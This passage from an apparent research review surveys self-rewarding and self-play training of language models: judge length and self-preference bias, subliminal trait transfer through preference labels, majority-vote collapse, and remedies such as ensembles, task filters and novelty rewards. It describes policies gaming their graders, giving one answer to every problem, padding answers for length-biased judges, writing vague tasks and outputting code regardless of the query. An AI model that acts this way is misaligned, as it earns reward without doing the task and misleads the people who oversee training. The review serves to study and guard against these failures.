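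Prompted judges also tend to favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve language-model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. On overall quality, the two groups barely differed when the answers were of similar length, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than the annotators did. If answers lengthened each round, a loop that compared new answers with old ones would produce more pairs with such a large difference in length.

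### Self-preference, deserved and undeserved

A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tells these apart by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, which stand in for true quality. If the judge's score is higher than the gold one, the paper counts the difference as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such comparisons can still mistake confusion for favouritism. Suppose a model answers a hard question wrongly and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it doesn't know the answer, it may guess, and half of its guesses will favour its own mistake. They therefore had each judge repeat the comparison with another model's inferior answer in place of its own. Their measure is

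P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

They applied this correction to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the self-preference findings were no longer statistically significant. The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models show how much difference the correction makes. For those results, the prompts came from AlpacaEval, and three other language models decided by majority vote which answer was inferior.

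| Size of Qwen2.5 judge (parameters) | Picks its own inferior answer | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

In this model family, self-preference grew with size. The largest judge seldom picked its own answer when it was worse, but it did so about twice as often as it picked another model's worse answer. The smallest judges look the most biased in the uncorrected figures, but they were close to guessing.

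Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reach a similar conclusion by another method. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They measured bias as how often a judge picked its own answer in such pairs, minus a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. More capable judges were often no less biased. However, the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the pairs counted as equal probably weren't. Having judges compare one aspect of quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

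Human labels give a more independent check. Mikhailov and colleagues measured, for twelve combinations of a judge and a related answer-writing model, whether the judge favoured that model's answers more than annotators and unrelated judges did. It did in nine of the twelve, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, where opinions differ most, and weakest for safety. Only one annotator labelled each pair of answers, though a second person reviewed the label.

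Together, these studies suggest that self-preference exists but that early reports overstated it, and that its size has to be measured for each judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. The study describes the rest as an affinity for the judge's own kind of output, which can occur without the judge knowing who wrote the answer.

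The effect of self-preference on a training loop depends on where the answers come from. If a judge adds 0.5 to the score of every answer it wrote, the bonus cancels when it compares two of its own answers. Self-rewarding training uses such pairs, so a uniform bonus does no harm there. The bonus matters if it is larger for answers that are more typical of the model, since training would then make those answers more common. It also matters when a pair contains answers from different models, or when the judge compares its own model's answers with a rival's to measure progress.

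### Leakage between related models

Self-preference can still occur when separate models write the training data and judge the results, if those models are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges favour student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias was larger for smaller students and for some types of question, and was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

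Suppose a large model writes 10,000 example answers, a small model trains on them, and a newer version of the large model judges the small model's answers from before and after training. If the small model has learned the large model's style, the judge may rate the later answers higher even if their content is no better. Using the same judge to label pairs for the next round would reinforce the style again. Each round would then add some new bias, as in the 0.02 example, even if no grader learned from another grader's labels.

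The relationship between the grading model and the model being graded does not reliably predict the direction of the bias. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, GPT-5's grading was biased towards GPT-4's answers by 11.0 points, while GPT-4o-mini's was biased against them by 7.0.

### Traits that the text does not show

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, which makes the trait harder for a reader to notice than a style. They call this subliminal learning. A model with the trait writes number sequences or code, and a student model trained on them acquires the trait, even if the researchers filter the data first.

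A judge can have the same effect without writing anything. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as student and judge. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A system prompt told the judge that it loved a certain animal, and the researchers calculated how much this raised the judge's probability for each sequence, compared with a neutral system prompt. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. DPO on labels from a judge told that it loved lions raised the student's preference for lions in multiple-choice questions, and DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it. Labels for cats had a similar effect, but those for pandas had very little.

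Subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything that an ordinary judge responds to, which makes the hidden signal unusually strong. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's full score. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy makes several attempts at each prompt. Each attempt's reward becomes an advantage:

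advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Kim and Choi had students write lists of invented words or numbers, and matched each run with another whose judge had a different favorite animal. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list. Two failed a check on the lists, and 17 showed a statistically significant transfer.

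The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual answers barely changed. When the researchers instead used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some students' answers did take on those traits.

The transfer works through small differences in which lists the judge scores highly. In the runs with invented words, judges slightly preferred strings that shared letters with their animal's name. In the runs with numbers, the animal changed which sizes of number they preferred. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference for an animal by

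the sum, over all attempts, of advantage × k

where k is how much the student's preference for the animal rises when that attempt becomes more likely. The trait therefore passes only if the judge gives extra points to lists with a positive k. Judges built on a different model family gave their extra points to other lists, and the researchers detected no transfer from them.

Self-rewarding training is a favourable setting for hidden traits because the judge and student are the same network. Using a judge from another model family should reduce the risk, although failing to detect such a small effect doesn't prove that it is absent.

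### The self-confirming loop

The routes so far concern tastes. A model can also reinforce plain mistakes, and these are easier to study because the right answer is known. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examined training in which a model answers each question several times and its own answers determine the reward. They focused on two rules:

- **Majority vote:** an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.
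- **Frequency:** an answer earns the share of attempts that gave the same answer.

Suppose 60% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and 10% give a different wrong one. With an answer key, the right answer would score 1 and the others 0. Under majority vote, the common wrong answer scores 1 too high and the right answer 1 too low, so the average error across attempts is 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. Under frequency scoring, the errors are 0.6 for the common wrong answer, 0.7 for the right one and 0.1 for the other, so the average error is 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.58.

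This average error is the first of the study's three measures:

- **Reward noise** is the average absolute difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward it should get.
- **Self-feedback** is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward that the policy's own attempts would have given it. It equals 1 when a single policy supplies all the votes.
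- **Symmetry bias** compares two ratios. The first is the total under-reward of right answers divided by the total over-reward of wrong ones. The second is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is what the first ratio would be if errors were equally common among right and wrong answers. The measure is the first minus the second, so a negative value means too much over-reward.

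The symmetry bias becomes negative if we combine the question above with an easier one that the model gets right 90% of the time, with equal numbers of attempts at each. Majority vote makes no errors on the easier question, so across both questions under-reward is still half as large as over-reward, a ratio of 0.5. The model's attempts are 60% right and 40% wrong overall, a ratio of 1.5. The symmetry bias is therefore −1.

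### The arithmetic experiment

Tan and colleagues tested each measure separately on 375,000 newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. They started from correct rewards and added errors, varying the total amount of error, the balance between over- and under-reward, or how closely the errors followed the model's own predictions. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

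More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At the same noise level, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Errors that followed the model's own predictions did substantially more damage than errors that didn't. Strong self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

The researchers then trained the model with ordinary majority voting and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards during training.

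| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped about as much as correcting every under-reward. This comparison alone would be unfair, because over-rewards made up most of the noise, so correcting them fixed more errors. The experiment with constant noise avoids this problem and also suggests that over-rewards do more harm.

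### Why over-reward does more damage

The study used GRPO, whose advantage formula explains much of the difference. The table applies the formula to ten attempts at the 60/30/10 question.

| Reward rule | Common wrong answer (6 attempts) | Right answer (3 attempts) | Other wrong answer (1 attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.65 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| Majority vote | +0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
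| Frequency | +0.78 | −0.89 | −2.00 |
| Majority vote, under-rewards corrected | +0.33 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| Majority vote, over-rewards corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the most common answer to a question is wrong, majority voting makes that mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. Correcting only the under-reward of the right answer gives it the same positive advantage as the mistake. Correcting only the over-reward of the mistake leaves every attempt with a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. It can still learn from questions where the majority is right, and there will be more of these as it improves. This is probably why correcting over-rewards alone was enough to reach 96%.

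The table also shows why frequency scoring helps so little. Frequency scoring cuts the average error from 0.90 to 0.58, but GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group, which gives the common mistake almost the same advantage as before. In the arithmetic experiment, frequency scoring reached 56.9% and majority voting reached 57.4%.

As in the two-answer example, whichever answer leads tends to extend its lead, so the loop tends to help on questions where the right answer starts ahead and to hurt where a wrong one does. The arithmetic results show both effects. Before training, the model's average accuracy was 41.5%, and it solved 89.2% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts. Training with majority voting raised its average accuracy to 57.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once to 60.2%, because the model lost right answers that it used to find occasionally. Training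 with an answer key raised both figures, to 93.2% and 95.5%.

### An ensemble as a remedy

Tan and colleagues propose to weaken the loop by taking votes from several policies instead of one. Their method, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), normally uses two copies of the same model and works as follows:

1. Each copy writes eight answers to every question, and the method pools all 16.
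2. The method estimates how confident the ensemble is in its most common answer, using both the number of votes and the probabilities the copies gave to their words. Call this confidence α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Each answer earns α × (its majority-vote reward) + (1 − α) × (its share of the pooled votes).
4. The method selects which answers to train on. It uses fewer copies of the most common answer when α is low, which limits the damage if that answer is wrong.
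5. Each copy trains on a different part of the questions, so that the two drift apart and make different mistakes.

After training, the researchers merge the copies into a single model. The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and six sets of competition problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| The model as its own written judge | 13.4% |
| Frequency | 27.1% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% |
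| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% |
| RLER | 37.5% |
| Answer key | 38.9% |

The paper's headline figures are a 6.2% gain over the best earlier method and a 3.6% gap to training with an answer key. Both are relative, and the differences in percentage points are 2.2 and 1.4. On a broader test covering 14 subjects, the method led Co-rewarding by only 0.3 points. Self-judging did worse than no training, so a written verdict isn't necessarily safer than a vote.

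On the arithmetic problems, RLER reached 71.5% with four copies, compared with 60.4% for the best alternative without labels and 93.2% with the answer key. Most of the improvement came from the ensemble, since majority voting across it reached 67.6% without the other parts of the method. The gap of more than 20 points between RLER and the answer-key result shows that the ensemble weakened the loop but did not remove it. On competition problems where the ensemble's majority was wrong, selecting answers reduced the reward noise only from 65.5% to 50.5%.

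An ensemble can correct only mistakes that its members don't share. At the start of training, the two copies were nearly identical, and their joint vote was only 0.5 points more accurate than the average member. The advantage grew to 4.9 points, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Using models from different developers may also help less than one would hope. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study made an error, another of the five was also wrong in 69% of cases. A majority vote of those five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

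### Bias measured over several rounds

Few experiments follow a particular bias from one round to the next. One example is Meta-Rewarding, where the judge's scores rose. In another, Tan and colleagues found that reward noise built up and drifted towards over-reward during training with a single policy's votes. Neither study estimated anything like a constant g.

*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) measured bias across rounds of debate in which a judge and a critic discuss a verdict. The judges' bias rose sharply after the first round and then stayed near that level, which shows that a bias can jump once without continuing to grow. This isn't evidence about training, because the models' weights don't change during a debate.

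Magistrali and colleagues ran their hidden-trait experiment for a second round. The student from the first round wrote new number sequences, the same judge labelled them, and the student trained again. The table shows the difference in preference for the target animal between training on the judge's labels and training on reversed labels.

| Animal | Fine-tuning on chosen sequences, round 1 | Round 2 | DPO, round 1 | Round 2 |
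|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The transmitted traits strengthened over rounds with fine-tuning, as the paper's abstract reports, but with DPO the effect shrank for all three animals. The second round of fine-tuning added less than the first: 0.70 compared with 1.22 for cats, 1.46 with 2.26 for lions, and 0.57 with 1.35 for pandas. If the judge's influence had been equal in both rounds, the effect would have doubled. For cats, the second-round increase came entirely from the run with reversed labels, as the preference in the normal run did not change.

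The judge in this experiment was frozen, so the results show how a policy responds to repeated labels from a biased grader, not whether the grader's own bias would grow. The judge also supplied probabilities, which is unusual. When the researchers instead gave an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B the animal-loving system prompt and asked which of two sequences it preferred, its labels did not move the student in the intended direction for any of the three animals.

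## When the model learns to exploit its own grader

A policy with a bias towards long answers or a favourite animal is still doing its task. Longer training against a weak grader can lead it to abandon the task because something else earns a higher score.

An inherited bias is present from the start, in the grader's labels or the policy's own answers, and training passes it on or strengthens it. In Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, for example, majority voting mostly strengthened wrong answers that the model already favoured. In active exploitation, optimisation produces behaviour that was rare or absent at the start and that scores well for reasons unrelated to the question, such as replying "1" to every mathematics problem.

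### Early gains from majority votes

Researchers produced exactly that reply in 2025 with a method called self-rewarded training (SRT). Despite the name, it involves no written grades. The policy writes 32 solutions to each problem, and each one that matches the majority answer earns 1. A solution's advantage is

advantage = its reward − average reward of the other 31 solutions

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base. They tested both on recent competition problems and compared the results with those from training on an answer key.

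| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-12K, the easier set | about the same gain as with the answer key | stable |
| AIME competitions, 1983–2023 | as good as the answer key or better | mixed |
| DAPO, a harder set | early gain close to the answer key's, then collapse | collapse |

The policy's votes also became more accurate, so each update improved the labels for the next one. This is possible because a vote can be right more often than a single attempt. If a policy solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins nearly every vote. Training then makes that answer more common, and some of the improvement carries over to problems where the vote had been wrong.

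Both models belong to the Qwen family, which limits how far the early gains generalise. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that gains from training without labels can also come from meaningless rewards or from test problems the model had already seen. It describes the question of when such training works as unsettled.

### Why one answer to everything earns full reward

On DAPO, accuracy eventually fell suddenly on every test set, while training with the answer key kept improving the model. After 1,200 steps, the collapsed model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, for the following reasons:

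1. The reward compares the 32 solutions only with one another. It doesn't depend on the problem or the right answer.
2. The average reward on a problem is the share of solutions that give the most common answer. If 60% agree, the average is 0.6, whether they are right or wrong.
3. The maximum average is 1, which requires all 32 solutions to agree on every problem.
4. A policy can reach this maximum by settling on one answer for each problem, or by giving one answer to all problems.
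5. The second way is easier on a large dataset. An answer memorised for one problem earns nothing on the next, whereas a habit of answering 1 works immediately on problems the policy has never seen.

Once the habit is established, the reward also makes recovery harder. Suppose 31 solutions give the answer 1 and a single solution gives the right answer. The right one gets an advantage of −1, and the others get about +0.03 each. If all 32 agree, every advantage from the vote is zero. Only the KL penalty then pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and in these runs it was too weak.

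*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why the most likely answer becomes the same for every prompt. That depends on the network using the same weights for all problems, as in step 5.

A smaller SRT experiment fits this explanation. The researchers trained the model on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, again without an answer key. For nearly every problem, the model's repeated attempts came to give the same answer, but accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the attempts soon agreed on all of them, which ended the updates before the model could learn to give one answer to every problem.

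A model can also exploit the vote while it is still able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training put no pressure on the model to drop the correct working.

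### What delayed the collapse

The SRT researchers tested three remedies.

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on the other test sets, so a small labelled sample was enough to find it.
- **Labels from a fixed model.** The original model voted on every problem before training began, and the policy trained on those stored answers. Training was stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary SRT.
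- **Easier problems.** They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and its accuracy was comparable to training with the answer key on the whole set.

Stored labels work because the model can no longer change what counts as correct by answering 1. But they also preserve the original model's mistakes for the rest of training, so a fixed bias replaces the risk of exploitation.

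The researchers could choose the easy problems without an answer key by taking those on which the original model's answers agreed most. On these problems the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little to gain from a universal answer. The researchers warn that collapse could still happen with longer training.

Other methods change the reward rule. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises all attempts at a problem when too few of them agree, and also penalises overconfident answers. The first rule keeps weak majorities from becoming labels, but it can't detect a universal answer, because every attempt agrees on it. *Co-rewarding*, the strongest earlier method in Tan and colleagues' comparison, attributes collapse to having a single source of supervision and adds a second one. This helps unless a universal answer also satisfies the second source.

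### Filtering the tasks that a model writes

People supplied the problems in all these experiments. In other forms of self-play, a proposer writes the problems and a solver answers them, and one network often does both. Training can then raise the reward by changing the problems as well as the answers.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, examined this with Qwen3-4B-Base. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The researchers varied three parts of the system:

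- **The solver's reward** was either 1 for matching the program's real output, or the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- **The proposer's reward** was 1 minus the solver's success rate, so harder tasks earned more. The researchers measured success against either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed.
- **The filter**, when on, admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

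They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single integer. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | Real output | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
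| Agreement | Proposer's claim | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Real output | Proposer's claim | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | Real output | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Proposer's claim | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the filter, all four Python runs collapsed. The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. The solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied between executions, so the reward no longer indicated whether a prediction was good. Programs in the artificial language always give the same output, and solvers trained on them with the same two reward schemes stayed near their starting accuracy.

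Pu and colleagues conclude that stability requires a strict filter, whatever the reward, and that the filter is enough with every reward they tried. They recommend that developers focus more on which tasks enter training and less on refining the reward.

The Python results support this advice, but the filter has to run each program, which brings outside information into the loop even when the reward uses none. The SRT results also suggest that filtering tasks may not be enough elsewhere, since an agreement reward led to collapse even on the DAPO problems, which had known, unambiguous answers. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, so their filter might have delayed a collapse rather than prevented it.

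They also report what they call a paradox. Among the Python runs with an agreement reward and no filter, the one that rewarded the proposer using real outputs collapsed faster. They think its proposer wrote cleaner tasks, which let the solver learn to agree more quickly. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The effect also may not be general, because in the artificial language, the run that rewarded the proposer this way ended with the higher accuracy of the two.

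### Vague tasks and long answers

No program can check whether an essay question is well posed, so *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model to judge tasks and answers. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task about it. A solver, which hasn't seen the article, searches for information and writes an answer. The judge uses the article to write a rubric and then grades the answer from 0 to 1.

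The challenger earns most when the task is moderately difficult for the solver. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, it gets

reward = 1 − 2 × |solver's average score − 0.5|

An average score of 0.5 earns a reward of 1, 0.7 earns 0.6, and 0 or 1 earns nothing. The judge also checks that the task names its subject clearly and relates to the article, and a task that fails either check gets none of this reward.

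When the researchers removed these checks, the challenger began to write generic tasks that ignored the article. The solver's answers to them still got middling scores, so the challenger kept its reward. A middling score can mean either that a task is demanding or that it is too vague to answer well.

The solver exploited a different flaw, the judge's tendency to give long answers higher scores. SCOPE normally counters this by reducing the score of answers above a certain length. Without that penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers. It eventually shortened its reasoning to make room for them in its limited space for text, and training collapsed.

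| Version of SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | Average on eight open-ended tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full method, three rounds | 43.1 |
| Without the checks on tasks | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |

The three trained versions had similar scores through the second round, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed both failures. Each round had only 20 training steps for the challenger and 20 for the solver. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the tests, so the final figures don't depend on the judge that the solver had trained against.

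The quality of the rubrics mattered more than the size of the model applying them. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average score by 2.8 points, while changing the size of the model that graded answers shifted the score by at most 0.7 points. The smaller rubric writer often left out specific facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could meet its criteria.

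### Language Self-Play against a trained reward model

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) set up a more direct contest, graded by a trained reward model. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both the challenger, which writes queries, and the solver, which answers them. The solver earns the reward model's score, and the challenger earns the negative of the solver's average score, so the challenger gains by writing queries that the solver answers badly.

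The challenger can easily get a bad answer by writing a meaningless query. The KL penalty discourages this by keeping the challenger close to ordinary language, but some runs still turned into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also exploited an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project by answering most queries with Python code, whether or not the query needed any.

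Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score, from 0 to 7, to the rewards of both players. A frozen copy of the original model awards the points, two for the clarity of the query and five for the answer. The challenger's reward becomes

− average reward-model score + average quality score

Suppose the answers to a nonsense query have an average reward of 0 and a quality score of 1, while the answers to a hard but sensible query have an average reward of 2 and a quality score of 6. If the challenger's reward is just the negative of the average reward, it gets 0 for the nonsense query and −2 for the sensible one, so training favors nonsense. Adding the quality score changes these rewards to 1 and 4, so training favors the sensible query.

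The researchers report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they give no measurements over very long runs. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the quality score won 40.6% of comparisons against the original model and the version without it won 40.1%, a difference too small to mean much. The gap was larger when both versions started from a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That model won 40.9% before self-play. Self-play with the quality score raised this to 43.1%, while self-play without the score lowered it slightly to 40.0%.

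The quality score probably also introduced a bias. The full method did worse on a part of AlpacaEval made up of typical chatbot queries, which the researchers attribute to training on orderly, structured queries.

### Running out of new tasks

A task can pass every check and still teach the solver nothing if the solver has practised many similar ones. *OCNR*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes "iteration collapse", in which self-play improves a model for some rounds and then makes it worse. The paper attributes this to the task writer drifting towards a narrow range of familiar problems, even when the method encourages varied wording.

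The proposed remedy is a novelty reward. A detector learns to recognise problems the solver has already seen, using the solver's internal representations of a store of past training problems. It is a one-class detector, meaning it needs examples only of old problems. If a proposed task looks too familiar, the task writer receives a penalty. The paper reports that, in experiments on mathematics and code, this prevented the decline and let models improve for many more rounds.

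Rewarding novelty alone would favor strange or impossible tasks, so this penalty has to be combined with a reward for problems the solver can learn from. The penalty also doesn't guarantee an endless supply of usable tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictest run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training, and the solver stopped improving.

In SCOPE, the researchers stopped training the challenger, which writes the tasks, after the first round. The solver's average score on those tasks then rose to 0.71, which means they had become too easy. Over the next two rounds, the solver gained only 0.8 points on the eight tests, compared with 3.4 when the challenger kept training.

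### What carries over to trained reward models

Only Language Self-Play used a trained reward model. SRT rewarded agreement, Pu and colleagues used agreement or program output, and SCOPE used a prompted judge.

The universal answer works only under rules that reward agreement. A reward model doesn't score an answer by whether it matches others, so replying "1" to a request for a condolence letter should score badly. The equivalent risk with a reward model is a style that it overrates on almost any prompt, such as Python code in Language Self-Play.

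If a reward model labels its own training pairs and the answers all become identical, it would have no pairs to learn from and training would stall. It is more dangerous if the answers all share a style but still differ somewhat, because the reward model could keep labelling pairs and learn to favour that style even more. None of these studies tested this, since they all used either a fixed rule or a frozen judge or reward model.

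Failures in the task writer are more likely to carry over to trained reward models. SCOPE's challenger failed simply because its grader gave vague tasks middling scores, and a trained reward model could easily do the same. Pu and colleagues' filter is harder to transfer because it relies on running a program.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign of exploitation is that reward rises while accuracy falls on problems with known answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. In the two Python runs with an agreement reward and no filter, the gap reached nearly 1.0, the maximum, within about 200 steps. Kuba and colleagues saw a milder version with the OpenAssistant reward model, where higher rewards in training didn't lead to better AlpacaEval results.

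Some other signs don't require known answers:

| Sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| A sudden jump in the KL divergence from the starting model | SRT on DAPO |
| The same final answer to unrelated problems | SRT on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-3B on science questions |
| Longer answers with less reasoning before them | Kwan and colleagues |
| Generic tasks that ignore their source | Kwan and colleagues |
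| New tasks that resemble earlier ones | *OCNR* |

Loss of variety can be easy to miss. In the SRT collapse, the final answers became identical while the text around them became more random. A developer who measured only the randomness of the text would have seen variety increase, so comparing final answers across different problems is safer.

The choice of test also affects how early a failure becomes visible. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues gave each program that failed the filter a fixed probability of entering training. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer's reward depended on the outputs it claimed.

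When failed programs had a 5% chance of getting through, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on a separate output-prediction test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on that test was still 0.651 at a 20% chance, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so a developer watching only that average would have seen no decline. The average reached 0.619 when no failed programs got through.

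The 5% leak wasn't always harmless either. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced the same leak. By step 500, accuracy on output prediction was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in a run without the leak. It is unclear why a late leak would do more damage than one present from the start, and the difference may be due to variation between runs.

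## How much outside information keeps the loop stable

Once a closed loop starts, it receives no new evidence about quality, so any improvement has to come from abilities the model already has. The usual candidate is judgment, since a model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. The size of that advantage limits how much the loop can improve without outside information.

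### The gap between judging and writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the advantage directly. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and graded every one. The researchers then dropped the answers with low grades and calculated

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 53.2% of Qwen-1.5 7B's answers were right. Among the answers it judged correct, 57.2% were right, a gap of about 4 points. Fine-tuning the model on those answers can improve its accuracy by roughly that much. If the gap is zero, the model's grades contain nothing useful for training.

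A model that already answers most questions correctly has little room for a large gap, so the researchers also divided each question's gap by the share of answers that were still wrong. When Qwen-1.5 models graded on a ten-point scale, this relative gap rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion. Song and colleagues describe the rise with training compute as steady, but in their results the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap (5.5%) than the 4-billion-parameter model (6.9%).

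On some tasks, models gained almost nothing from grading their own answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no Qwen-2 model gained even one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs the same fact to recognise the right answer as to write it.

Self-grading should help with Sudoku, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, it raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't check grids reliably.

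The researchers also let models grade one another. The gap was wider with larger graders and narrower with larger writers, whose mistakes were harder to spot. This suggests that a frozen grader will become less useful as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

### Why the gains level off

A short calculation shows how a loop can use up its advantage. For a given question, let t be the chance that the grader accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the policy trains on the accepted answers and learns to reproduce them, then

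new odds of a right answer = old odds × t / f

If the ratio t / f is 3, even odds of a right answer become 3 to 1 after one round and 9 to 1 after two. A grader with a ratio above 1 on every question would eventually bring accuracy close to 100%. Real graders prefer the wrong answer on some questions, and each round makes the right answer rarer on those questions.

Suppose a policy starts at 50% accuracy on every question. The ratio stays at 3 on 70% of the questions and at 1/3 on the other 30%.

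| Round | Average accuracy | Gain in the round | Questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 10 points | 100% |
| 2 | 66% | 6 points | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 3 points | 83% |
| 4 | 70% | 1 point | 75% |

Accuracy can't go above 70%, the share of questions on which the grader favours right answers. More rounds bring the policy closer to that limit, but only a better grader can raise it. Meanwhile, the policy stops producing right answers that it used to give occasionally, which makes later correction harder.

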